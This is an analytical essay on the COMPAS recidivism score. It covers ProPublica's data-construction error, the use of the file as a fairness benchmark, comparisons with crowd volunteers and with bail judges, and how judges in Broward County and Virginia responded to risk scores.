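White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for every offence, though much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 percent of simple assaults had a Black offender, police made an arrest in 26 percent of cases. In and around Nashville, 57 percent of simple assaults had a Black offender and 54 percent led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police cooperate less.

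Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of the crime and found that the odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for white offenders in robberies and 3 or 4 percent higher in assaults. They found no significant difference for murder or rape. These estimates are fragile, because the association with race weakened or reversed in some subsets, such as crimes with Black victims. The researchers therefore reject arrest as a reliable measure even of violent offending. Their data also leave out crimes not reported to the police, which included about three in five violent victimisations in 2019.

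Still, nothing here suggests that violent arrests generally exaggerate Black offending. If anything, a violence score calibrated on arrests would understate it. Flores and colleagues found that 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants with a high violence score were rearrested for a violent offence. Those rates are too high because ProPublica's violent-crime file leaves out everyone whose new offences were all non-violent, and this omission may also distort the racial gap. But police would have to be much more likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones for the score to overstate Black defendants' risk.

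The general score is harder to defend this way. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the national evidence on drug arrests includes no figure for Broward County to compare with the 6.5 percent. So the general score may still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime, even though it does not overstate their risk of rearrest.

### The reoffenders who should not have been in the file

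ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new charge, but it kept those who had one, because its rule included anyone who had either been free for two years or reoffended within two years. If 25 of 100 people scored in December 2014 reoffended before the records ended, the file would contain only those 25, so everyone scored that month would appear to have reoffended.

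Barenstein found the mistake when he plotted the people in the file by the date they were scored. He counted 998 reoffenders scored after the cut-off. In ProPublica's file, 3,251 of 7,214 people reoffended, or 45.1 percent. Without those 998, the figure is 2,253 of 6,216, or 36.2 percent. Moving the cut-off back to January 2014, to allow for time spent in jail, gives almost the same rate, 36.3 percent.

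The false positive rate did not change, because the mistake added nobody who had not reoffended. The false negative rate barely changed, because about 62 percent of the 998 extra reoffenders had a higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders. Predictive values depend on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The mistake raised the positive predictive value from 52 to 61 percent by adding 623 correct higher-risk labels and no wrong ones.

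Barenstein's counts by race give these rates:

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 42.8% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 54.6% | 48.6% |
| Low scorers who reoffended | 35.0% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 21.6% |

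ProPublica's main finding therefore holds after its mistake is corrected. Northpointe used the same file without noticing the problem, so its figures need correcting too. The share of higher-risk labels that were wrong rises from 37 to 45 percent for Black defendants and from 41 to 51 percent for white defendants.

The correction also widens the gap in positive predictive value, which just missed significance in the original file, from 3.8 to 6.0 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.4, p ≈ 0.008). This is evidence against exact predictive parity, but the difference still favours Black defendants. Black reoffenders would now have to be 12 percent more likely to be caught than white reoffenders, up from 6.5 percent, before the label overstated Black defendants' risk of reoffending.

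In the corrected file, 32 percent of white defendants got a higher-risk label and 30 percent reoffended, so ProPublica's July argument that COMPAS underestimated the number of white reoffenders fails. The argument from base rates still holds, because the odds of reoffending in that file were 1.73 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, up from 1.63 in the original.

The disputed p-value of 0.057 is not affected, because the survival model did not use the two-year file.

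### Wrong matches and other faults

ProPublica found matching errors, caused by wrongly entered names and birth dates, in 3.75 percent of the 400 cases it checked. At that rate, about 270 people in the two-year file would have the wrong record. A missed match can make a reoffender look like someone who did not reoffend, and a false match can do the opposite.

Errors on this scale could not plausibly produce a 21-point gap in the false positive rate, but they matter much more for a result close to the threshold for statistical significance. Among the 854 white defendants with a higher-risk label in the original file, one would expect about 32 wrong matches. If just one of the 505 counted as reoffenders had not in fact reoffended, the gap in positive predictive value would have been statistically significant.

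ProPublica also calculated people's ages as of April 2016 instead of the day they were scored, which makes them one to three years too old and further weakens its adjustment for age. Barenstein was unsure whether the records would show a new offence by someone who had moved to another state. No records can show what people kept in jail by a judge would have done if released.

A p-value accounts only for sampling error. In ProPublica's file, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reoffending rate runs from 43.9 to 46.2 percent, but the corrected rate is 36.2 percent, far outside that range. Adding more defendants would not have fixed this error or revealed how many crimes the police missed.

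### Scores for people awaiting trial

Flores and colleagues objected that the recidivism scales were built for people already convicted. In support, they pointed out that ProPublica took its definition of recidivism from a validation study that described predictions for people on probation. ProPublica had excluded probationers and parolees from its data, in their view without an acceptable reason.

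Northpointe had questioned whether the people in the file were awaiting trial. ProPublica replied in July that the county's data recorded each person's legal status when they were scored, and that it had kept the pretrial scores because Broward County used the tool mainly for pretrial decisions. That use justifies testing the tool on these defendants, but not applying the results to parole or sentencing elsewhere.

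Bao and colleagues raise a different problem, the two-year window. A pretrial score is meant to cover the period until the case ends. If someone is arrested after that, the court should make a new assessment, but ProPublica counted the arrest against the old score. The two-year window does match Northpointe's description of what the score predicts. Broward County created the mismatch by using the general recidivism score at bail hearings, where it scored people awaiting trial on an outcome suited to people on probation.

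### The file as a benchmark

Computer scientists often test new methods for making predictions fairer on a few standard datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS file, though this work has little to do with Broward County. Bao and colleagues advised them to stop using the file this way. A method that equalises error rates on rearrest may make them less equal on actual crime, and researchers cannot detect this from a benchmark score. Some researchers know so little about the setting that they treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive".

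Bao and colleagues blame the publishing process for much of this. Reviewers expect a comparison with earlier work, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they use whatever data is freely available. Bao and colleagues advise researchers to use well-designed simulations when a paper needs only a test case, and to work with criminologists when it is about courts. They do not object to studies of the dataset itself, so their warning does not rule out reanalysing ProPublica's claims.

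Some papers partly acknowledge the data's limits. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method and cautions that the data contain no reliable ground truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, says the COMPAS data drew attention to fairness but lists their limitations as a general benchmark.

Most of the field seems to have kept using COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 30 studies that used it. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) found that researchers still commonly relied on COMPAS and two other flawed datasets, and assembled 44 datasets as an alternative. When they tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, the methods' rankings varied considerably and none was consistently best. Doing well on COMPAS is therefore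 weak evidence that a method will work on other data, even apart from the problems with arrest records.

Papers from 2026 still use the COMPAS file. Elzayn and Goldin tested their accounting identity on it, which is fairly harmless because the identity is arithmetic and holds whatever the labels mean. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) includes it among eight evaluations, several on less familiar data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses it as a case study of whether fairer algorithms would make the public less safe. Rearrest records can only partly answer that question, because it is about crime. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, samples defendants in a way that offsets biases in the data, but still describes the rearrest label as the "ground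 truth" about who reoffended.

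## Whether judges predict better or more fairly than the tool

Statistical tools usually predict reoffending more accurately than unaided people, although people can match the tools when shown only a few relevant facts. It is much less clear that the tools are fairer. Economists have found that New York's bail judges misjudge risk and release Black defendants less often than white defendants who would behave the same way. But those studies did not test COMPAS, and by the measure used on the judges, COMPAS's labels in Broward County also look unfair to Black defendants.

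### The case against going back to judges

Stucchio's case against returning decisions to judges required only that COMPAS be less biased than the judges. Flores and colleagues were more cautious. They allowed that policing, prosecutors or judges may already make the justice system biased against poor minorities, and argued that tools built on objective data could reduce that bias "from its current level". They did not endorse COMPAS, or the use of any such tool at sentencing.

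The argument assumes that judges are racially biased, that the tool is less biased by the same measure, and that judges' decisions follow the tool's predictions more closely when they see its scores. ProPublica's data contain scores and later arrests but no predictions by judges, so we cannot use them to test any of these assumptions.

Stucchio thought the tool's bias was too small to measure, and he asked whether anyone believed the same of the human system. But he had not measured the judges' bias. To run his test on them, he would have needed each judge's estimate of each defendant's risk, which Broward County did not record.

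Flores and colleagues relied on research about accuracy, writing that it was "no longer up for debate" that tools predict better than professional judgement alone. Even if that is true, it supports only part of their argument, because a more accurate predictor can still distribute its errors less fairly.

### Volunteers and COMPAS on the same defendants

In 2018 Julia Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no known training in criminal justice. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's two-year file and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted, yes or no, whether each would commit another crime within two years.

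Each description listed seven facts about the defendant's age, sex, current charge, and juvenile and adult record. After each answer, the volunteers were told whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority view counted as the crowd's prediction. A second group did the same task but was also told the defendant's race.

Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the crowd predicted correctly for 67 percent of the defendants and COMPAS for 65.2 percent. They made the same prediction for 69.2 percent. These figures are enough to test the difference in accuracy, because when two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right. Of the 308 defendants they disagreed on, the crowd was right on 163 and COMPAS on 145.

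The crowd's small lead could easily be luck, because a fair coin tossed 308 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in COMPAS's favour to 5.2 points in the crowd's. Both were wrong on another 185 defendants.

Individual volunteers were less accurate than the crowd. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent and averaged 62 percent. A judge at a bail hearing decides alone, so the individual figure is probably the better comparison, and COMPAS was more accurate than that average. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that this difference was statistically significant and objected that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as "just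 barely" ahead.

Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a talk described in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel said the lesson was that neither people nor machines predict well, not that people are as good as machines.

ProPublica's mistake in building the file strengthens that conclusion. In the file as published, a rule that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 55 percent of the time. Without the 998 reoffenders ProPublica should have left out, that rule is right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 66 percent. Dressel and Farid sampled from the uncorrected file, so about one in seven of their defendants probably did not belong in it, and the volunteers learned from the feedback to expect too much reoffending.

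### The crowd's errors by race

PBS's *Criminal Sentencing Algorithm No More Accurate Than Random People on the Internet* (2018) lists the error rates for the volunteers who did not know the defendants' race:

| | Crowd | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| False positive rate, white | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| Gap in points | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| False negative rate, Black | 29.2% | 30.9% |
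| False negative rate, white | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Gap in points | −11.1 | −17.0 |

The crowd made the same kinds of mistakes as COMPAS. The descriptions did not mention race, so prejudice against defendants the volunteers knew to be Black cannot explain this. The volunteers saw only facts such as age and prior offences, which differ on average between Black and white defendants, as do the base rates.

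The racial gaps were five or six points smaller for the crowd than for COMPAS, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion from that difference. If the sample had the same racial mix as the full file, it contained about 250 Black and 205 white defendants who did not reoffend. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in false positive rates would then be about 1 to 18 points for the crowd and about 7 to 23 for COMPAS.

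The crowd and COMPAS also perform similarly on Northpointe's measure, the share of predictions of reoffending that prove correct. At the full file's base rates, about 67 percent of the crowd's predictions of reoffending would have been correct for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, compared with about 64 and 57 percent for COMPAS.

Telling the second group of volunteers each defendant's race changed little overall. According to Bansak, their accuracy was 66.5 percent instead of 67.0, and their combined false positive rate was 32.4 percent instead of 32.3.

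If these volunteers were judges, their results would undermine the comparative argument, because the tool would have no advantage in fairness. But the volunteers read written descriptions, while judges see defendants in court. The bias that worried Stucchio could come from a face, a name, a manner of speaking or a lawyer's reputation, and a written description leaves all of these out. The experiment shows that people can assess a short record about as fairly as COMPAS scores a defendant, but it cannot show how fairly judges treat the defendants they see.

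### Objections to the experiment

Equivant said that COMPAS uses six inputs rather than 137. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-variable formula on the same data. A formula can fit chance patterns in one dataset and then do worse on new cases, which statisticians call overfitting.

Overfitting is a small danger with two variables and thousands of people. Lin and colleagues also addressed it in a later experiment by training a simple model on the 6,214 defendants whom Dressel and Farid had not sampled and testing it on the other 1,000. The model got 68 percent right. equivant's request for a test on data from elsewhere was more reasonable, since both sets of defendants came from Broward County.

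The company also saw the result as further confirmation that COMPAS works, because the tool matched a crowd of 20 and combining many predictions usually improves them. It may be right, but a county choosing a tool would also want to know what it would gain by using COMPAS instead of a two-variable formula that anyone can check, and equivant's reply does not answer that.

Holsinger and colleagues argued that the experiment gave the volunteers an unfair advantage over judges. The descriptions the volunteers read contained almost nothing except known predictors of reoffending, while a judge must also consider victim statements, family circumstances and much else that may be irrelevant or misleading. The volunteers also learned from 50 rounds of immediate feedback, which judges rarely get.

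They also speculated that a task called "Predicting Crime" attracted people who knew the subject, and that the $5 bonus for accuracy above 65 percent led some participants to look up the best predictors online. They gave no evidence that anyone had done so.

Bansak objected to measuring success by yes-or-no predictions, because they don't distinguish a 51 percent risk from a 95 percent risk, and a court may want to treat the two differently. He used the share of the 20 volunteers who predicted reoffending as the crowd's probability, and compared it with the probabilities from two statistical models given the same seven facts.

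His main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The crowd's vote shares scored 0.240. The 95 percent intervals were 0.203 to 0.222 for a logistic regression and 0.196 to 0.217 for a more complex model. Giving every defendant a 48 percent risk, the average in this sample, would have scored 0.250, so the vote shares were hardly better than a forecast that used no information about individuals.

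This is a harsh test for a vote, because if all 20 volunteers thought a defendant had a 55 percent risk, all would answer yes and Bansak's method would record a risk of 100 percent. He acknowledged that Dressel and Farid had never presented the votes as probabilities. When he measured only how well the crowd ranked defendants, its AUC of 0.709 was within the models' intervals under one way of calculating them and below the intervals under the other. He was testing what statistical methods can do in general and did not try to defend COMPAS.

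### What happens without feedback

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the most important of these objections with 645 new volunteers. They randomly assigned some to receive feedback and others none. Each volunteer chose a probability on a 30-point scale rather than answering yes or no, and payment depended on how close the probabilities came to the outcomes.

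For any new arrest, they largely reproduced the original result. They then asked about violent arrests of the same 1,000 defendants, which were much rarer. The table shows the share of predictions that were right, counting a probability above 50 percent as a yes:

| Outcome | Share of defendants with it | Volunteers, no feedback | Volunteers, feedback | COMPAS | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
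| Any arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent arrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The volunteers overestimated the risk of violence even though the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate. Those who saw outcomes gradually corrected themselves, and the 83 percent covers only their last ten answers. The others did not improve enough to approach that figure.

When predicting whether people would commit violence, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time and the volunteers 60 percent. A rule that predicts no violence from anyone is also right 89 percent of the time, so the gap is weaker evidence for COMPAS than it appears. The volunteers' main mistake was to predict violence too often. That is a serious mistake for a bail judge, though a court could correct it by showing judges how often the people they considered dangerous reoffended.

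Ranking people by risk is harder to teach. Lin and colleagues studied it using two other groups of offenders, whom local agencies had assessed with a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). Some volunteers saw only each offender's age, sex and past arrests, while others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of the LSI-R's ten risk factors, such as work, friends and drinking.

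With the short descriptions, volunteers ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. Longer descriptions improved the models' rankings but not the volunteers'. In a group of probationers from a southwestern state, 9 percent went back to prison or jail. The half that volunteers ranked riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back, compared with about 50 percent for a random half. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R and 80 percent for the researchers' own model. In a midwestern group with more reoffending, the figures were closer, at 57 percent for the volunteers, 62 percent for the LSI-R and 66 percent for the researchers' model.

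So the original result holds for the conditions that Dressel and Farid chose, which favoured people. Courtrooms are more like the conditions in which people did worse. Farid disagreed in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, saying that judges and probation officers accumulate a lot of information over the years and use it. But people learn to predict from experience only if they find out what happened. A judge may never learn what became of most defendants, and can't know what someone in jail would have done if released.

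Dressel made the better reply when she noted that COMPAS and the LSI-R are right only about 65 to 70 percent of the time. She thought courts should demand higher accuracy before they hold someone for weeks. Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, also warned against concluding that algorithms are better and "now we can all go home".

### Studies of professional judgement

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl argued that statistical prediction was almost always better. This literature was weaker than Flores and colleagues implied when they called the matter closed. Two-thirds of the studies in earlier systematic reviews of risk assessment dated from the 1980s or before, and 89 percent had serious methodological problems. In many, the "human judgement" was a legal or administrative decision, which may depend on much more than a prediction.

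Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, dealt with this by including only studies that compared tools directly with unstructured judgements of risk. They registered their plan in advance and found 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgements. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending significantly better. The result held across populations and settings, and after they allowed for the studies' risk of bias.

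This is the best evidence for the claim about accuracy. But it combines many tools, so any one of them could still do badly in a particular county. A more accurate ranking also does not determine which groups bear the errors.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing a tool with judges' real bail decisions is harder than comparing it with volunteers' predictions, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

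Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge notices something in court that the records omit, perhaps that some came with their families, and releases 60 people with a 20 percent risk of missing trial. She jails the other 40, whose risk is 50 percent. The records contain outcomes only for the 60. An algorithm trained on them will give all 100 defendants a risk of 20 percent, and an analyst who uses that figure for the people in jail will expect 8 of the 40 to miss trial if released, when in fact 20 would. The judge will look needlessly strict because the algorithm's data omit what she saw in court.

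Courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random offer a way around this. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 miss trial, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 and 15 miss trial. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If five of those ten missed trial, then 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the stricter judge's 80. The algorithm has done better with the same number of people in jail, and the analyst has not had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

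The method works in only one direction. The analyst can simulate jailing people whom a judge released, but cannot simulate releasing people whom every judge would jail, because there is no data on how they would behave after release. The method also tests a lenient judge and an algorithm together, which is not quite the same as testing the algorithm alone.

### New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Jon Kleinberg and his coauthor Sendhil Mullainathan were also two of the three researchers who proved the theorem on calibration and balance. New York judges were supposed to base release on the risk that a defendant would not return to court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024)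 describes this risk as difficult to predict even for experienced judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities.

Kleinberg and his co-authors trained a model on the defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, but not their race. Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court. The additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If the second most lenient fifth of judges had chosen their additional defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the riskiest, they could have prevented as many missed court dates with less than half the increase in jailing.

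The researchers also simulated a citywide policy based entirely on the model's predictions. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by 24.7 percent, from about 113 to 85 per 1,000 defendants. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates.

These are the study's most famous figures, and they rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison between lenient and strict judges does. The simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use the behaviour of released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done. When they repeated the simulation assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

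The results by race depend on what the designer asks the model to do. Black people made up 48.8 percent of the defendants.

| Who decides | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57.3% | 31.6% | |
| Model, ranking by risk alone | 59.8% | 30.2% | 24.7% |
| Model, equal jailing rates for every group | 48.8% | 33.2% | 23.0% |

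If it had ranked defendants by risk alone, the model would have made the jail population slightly more Black than the judges did. Requiring equal jailing rates removed the disparity and reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. In the Broward exercise by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the same requirement increased violent crime by 9 percent, but relative to the best possible algorithm, not to judges. An algorithm with such a constraint can therefore be much better than a court's current decisions even if it is considerably worse than the best possible algorithm.

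The New York study therefore supports the claim that an algorithm can be more accurate than judges and produce smaller racial disparities in detention, provided that someone builds it to do both. The study's model learned from many local cases and predicted missed court dates. COMPAS's general score predicts new arrests, and Northpointe did not design it to equalise outcomes between racial groups.

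### Mistakes or different priorities

A judge may depart from an algorithm's ranking for reasons other than misjudging the risk. She may care more about violence than about missed appointments, or hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such explanations and found that following the algorithm would reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

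The economist Ashesh Rambachan applied a stricter test, asking whether any consistent set of priorities, combined with accurate beliefs about risk and private information within stated limits, could explain a judge's pattern of releases. If none could, the judge must have been making systematic mistakes. Courthouse News reported his estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make such mistakes about defendants' risk. The figure is a minimum because the method counts judges as mistaken only when no such explanation fits their decisions. This finding is much weaker than the claim that an algorithm would improve on every judge.

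### Measuring discrimination by judges

New York judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants. That gap alone does not show discrimination, and neither does a higher average COMPAS score for Black defendants, because the groups may differ in how many people would miss court or commit a crime if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) therefore compares release rates for Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

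They again faced the problem that nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They solved it by estimating the average misconduct rate for each race, which takes less information than predicting each person's behavior. Suppose 29 percent of released Black defendants misbehave under judges who release 70 percent of Black defendants, 31 percent under judges who release 80 percent, and 33 percent under judges who release 90 percent. Extending the line suggests that about 35 percent would misbehave if judges released everybody.

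Simple arithmetic then gives the rates for people who would behave alike. These numbers are invented, for one judge with 100 defendants of each race:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 78 |
| Released and misbehaved | 20 | 18 |
| Would misbehave if all were free (estimate) | 35 | 28 |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 57% (20 of 35) | 64% (18 of 28) |
| Release rate among those who would not | 77% (50 of 65) | 83% (60 of 72) |

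The raw gap in release rates is 8 points. The gap is about 7 points among defendants who would misbehave if released and 6 among those who would not. The researchers average these two gaps, weighting each by that group's share of defendants, and count the result as discrimination.

In the real data, the release rate was 6.8 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, and 4.2 points of that gap, or about 62 percent, remained among people who would have behaved alike if released. The estimate depends on how one extends the line beyond the judges' actual release rates. It also covers every source of unequal treatment, including judges' use of accurate information about risk that differs by race. With a further model, Arnold and his co-authors found evidence both of that use of accurate information and of racial bias in the narrower sense, which comes from prejudice or false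 beliefs about a group.

This is the strongest evidence here that judges are biased, but defenders of COMPAS would have trouble citing it consistently. The release rate among people who would not misbehave is one minus a false positive rate, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured the same kind of gap that ProPublica had measured. Stucchio, like Flores and colleagues, would not accept that kind of gap as proof of bias in the tool.

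Black defendants in Broward County were 24 points more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS, and by this measure a gap of about 21 points remains among people with the same outcome. If only scores of 8 or more count as risky, the remaining gap is about 13 points. These figures are not directly comparable with the judges' 4.2 points because they describe risk labels rather than detention, and the location, the outcome and the share of people affected also differ.

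Arnold, Dobbie and Hull have also applied their approach to a machine-learning algorithm for New York bail decisions. They found that the algorithm discriminated against Black defendants too, although its training data did not include race. Critics who use error rates to argue that judges discriminate must apply the same measure to the algorithm. Showing that judges discriminate by the calibration standard instead requires evidence that they overstate Black defendants' risk, or hold them to a stricter standard at the same risk, which the 4.2 points alone do not provide.

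### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies compares COMPAS with the judges who used it:

| Study | Who made the human decisions | What they knew | Outcomes | Results by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Online volunteers | Seven facts, less than COMPAS | Known for all, as arrests | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Online volunteers | The same facts as the researchers' models | Known for all, as arrests or returns to custody | Not the subject |
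| Kleinberg and colleagues | New York judges | The file and the courtroom | Estimated for people in jail | Yes |
| Arnold, Dobbie and Hull | New York judges | The file and the courtroom | Averages estimated by race | Yes |

A proper test would have judges and the tool predict the same outcome for the same defendants. If the defendants differed, the judges might look better merely because theirs were easier to predict. A judge who is thinking about missed court dates will seem inaccurate if the analyst counts new arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another, that will distort the results for both the judges and the tool.

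A comparison of judges with the tool should give both the same facts if its purpose is to find out whether a formula weighs evidence better than a person does. If the purpose is to decide whether a county should buy the tool, the judges should have everything a hearing provides, including information the tool cannot use.

The analyst also has to choose the fairness measure before seeing the results. Judges could easily be fairer than COMPAS on false positive rates but less fair on calibration, or the reverse, and each side in the 2016 dispute could have cited the measure that favored it. Judges and COMPAS should also flag the same share of defendants, because error rates depend on the cut-off.

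Broward County could easily have collected the predictions needed for a comparison by asking the judge to write down each defendant's probability of reoffending before opening the COMPAS report. Even then, nobody would know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Addressing that problem would require several judges with randomly assigned cases, but one judge handled most of the hearings. In Dressel and Farid's sample of 1,000, the racial gap in false positive rates was 5 percentage points smaller for the crowd than for COMPAS. To have a good chance of distinguishing a difference of that size from luck, a study would also need roughly 8,000 to 12,000 defendants with known outcomes, more than ProPublica had in its whole two-year file.

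## What happens when judges are given a risk score

A judge may follow a risk score, ignore it, or override it for some defendants and not for others, so the racial gap in a court's decisions can be larger or smaller than the gap in its scores. In most of the American courts that researchers have studied, judges changed their decisions only modestly when they got a score. Where the racial gap in decisions changed, it tended to grow.

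### A fair score and unfair decisions

Suppose a county has 100 Black and 100 white defendants. A score labels 60 people in each group low risk and 40 higher risk, and the labels are equally reliable for both groups. Before the county bought the score, its judge jailed 50 of the Black defendants and 45 of the white ones.

| What the judge does with the score | Black defendants jailed | White defendants jailed |
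|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 | 45 |
| Jails everyone labelled higher risk and nobody else | 40 | 40 |
| Does the same, but also jails 15 low-risk Black defendants and 5 low-risk white ones | 55 | 45 |

In the last row, the racial gap is twice what it was without the score, even though the score treats both groups alike. A judge could also cancel out the bias of an unfair score.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects a judge's decisions. A tool can predict well, and better than judges do, without changing their decisions, because they may disregard it. Nearly all of the 2016 COMPAS dispute was about the first question.

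### Broward County

Bail hearings in Broward County last two to three minutes on average, according to *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019). A judge with so little time might rely heavily on the risk label or barely look at it. ProPublica found that people with higher scores stayed in jail slightly longer before trial, but cautioned that they may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond.

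To isolate the effect of the COMPAS labels, the economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants just above and just below the cut-offs between them. Someone at the top of the low range and someone at the bottom of the medium range have similar records and questionnaire answers, and are probably about equally poor, but they get different labels. If time in jail jumps at the boundary, the label is the likely cause. A bigger jump for one race would mean that judges react more strongly to the same label for defendants of that race. The method measures the label's effect only near the cut-offs, so it doesn't show how judges treat someone with a score of 1 or 10.

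Barenstein, citing Cowgill's 2018 study, writes that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores to guide bail decisions, and that the resulting jail time affects defendants' later behavior, including whether they reoffend. This complicates every test of the score on the Broward data, because a higher-risk label can help cause the outcome it predicts. For example, the label might keep a defendant in jail longer, and he might lose his job as a result and become more likely to be arrested again.

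*Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examined a later stage, sentencing. They collected more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People COMPAS labelled low risk were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people labelled high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the difference between the two groups grew.

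These findings are consistent if judges follow the labels without regard to race. Suppose judges used to confine 50 percent of Black defendants and 45 percent of white defendants, and now confine 60 percent of people with a higher-risk label and 20 percent of people with a low-risk label. In ProPublica's larger file, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Judges would then confine 44 percent of Black defendants and 34 percent of white defendants. Both rates would fall, but the gap between them would grow from 5 percentage points to about 10.

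A before-and-after comparison also reflects whatever else changed in the county. Broward was trying to reduce crowding in its jails when it bought COMPAS, and that effort may account for some of the fall in confinement. It seems less likely to explain why judges became harsher towards people with high scores. The result also depends on how well the researchers' model picked out comparable people from the earlier period.

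### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but found no detectable drop in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

Part of the reason is that judges were often lenient with young offenders. Youth raises the score, but judges have long considered young people less blameworthy. A judge who departs from the recommendation for this reason is pursuing a different goal and has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

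Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been locked up, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

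Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide. In the courts that seemed to use it most, however, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Those courts chose to use the score heavily, so they may have differed from other courts in other ways. Being young, married or employed predicted a more lenient sentence than the tool recommended, while being Black predicted a longer one.

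Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. When the tool recommended an alternative such as probation, low-risk offenders were 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Black offenders still fared worse. These results are consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding on incarceration because their finding covers all offenders, and harsher sentences for people with high scores can offset leniency for people with low ones.

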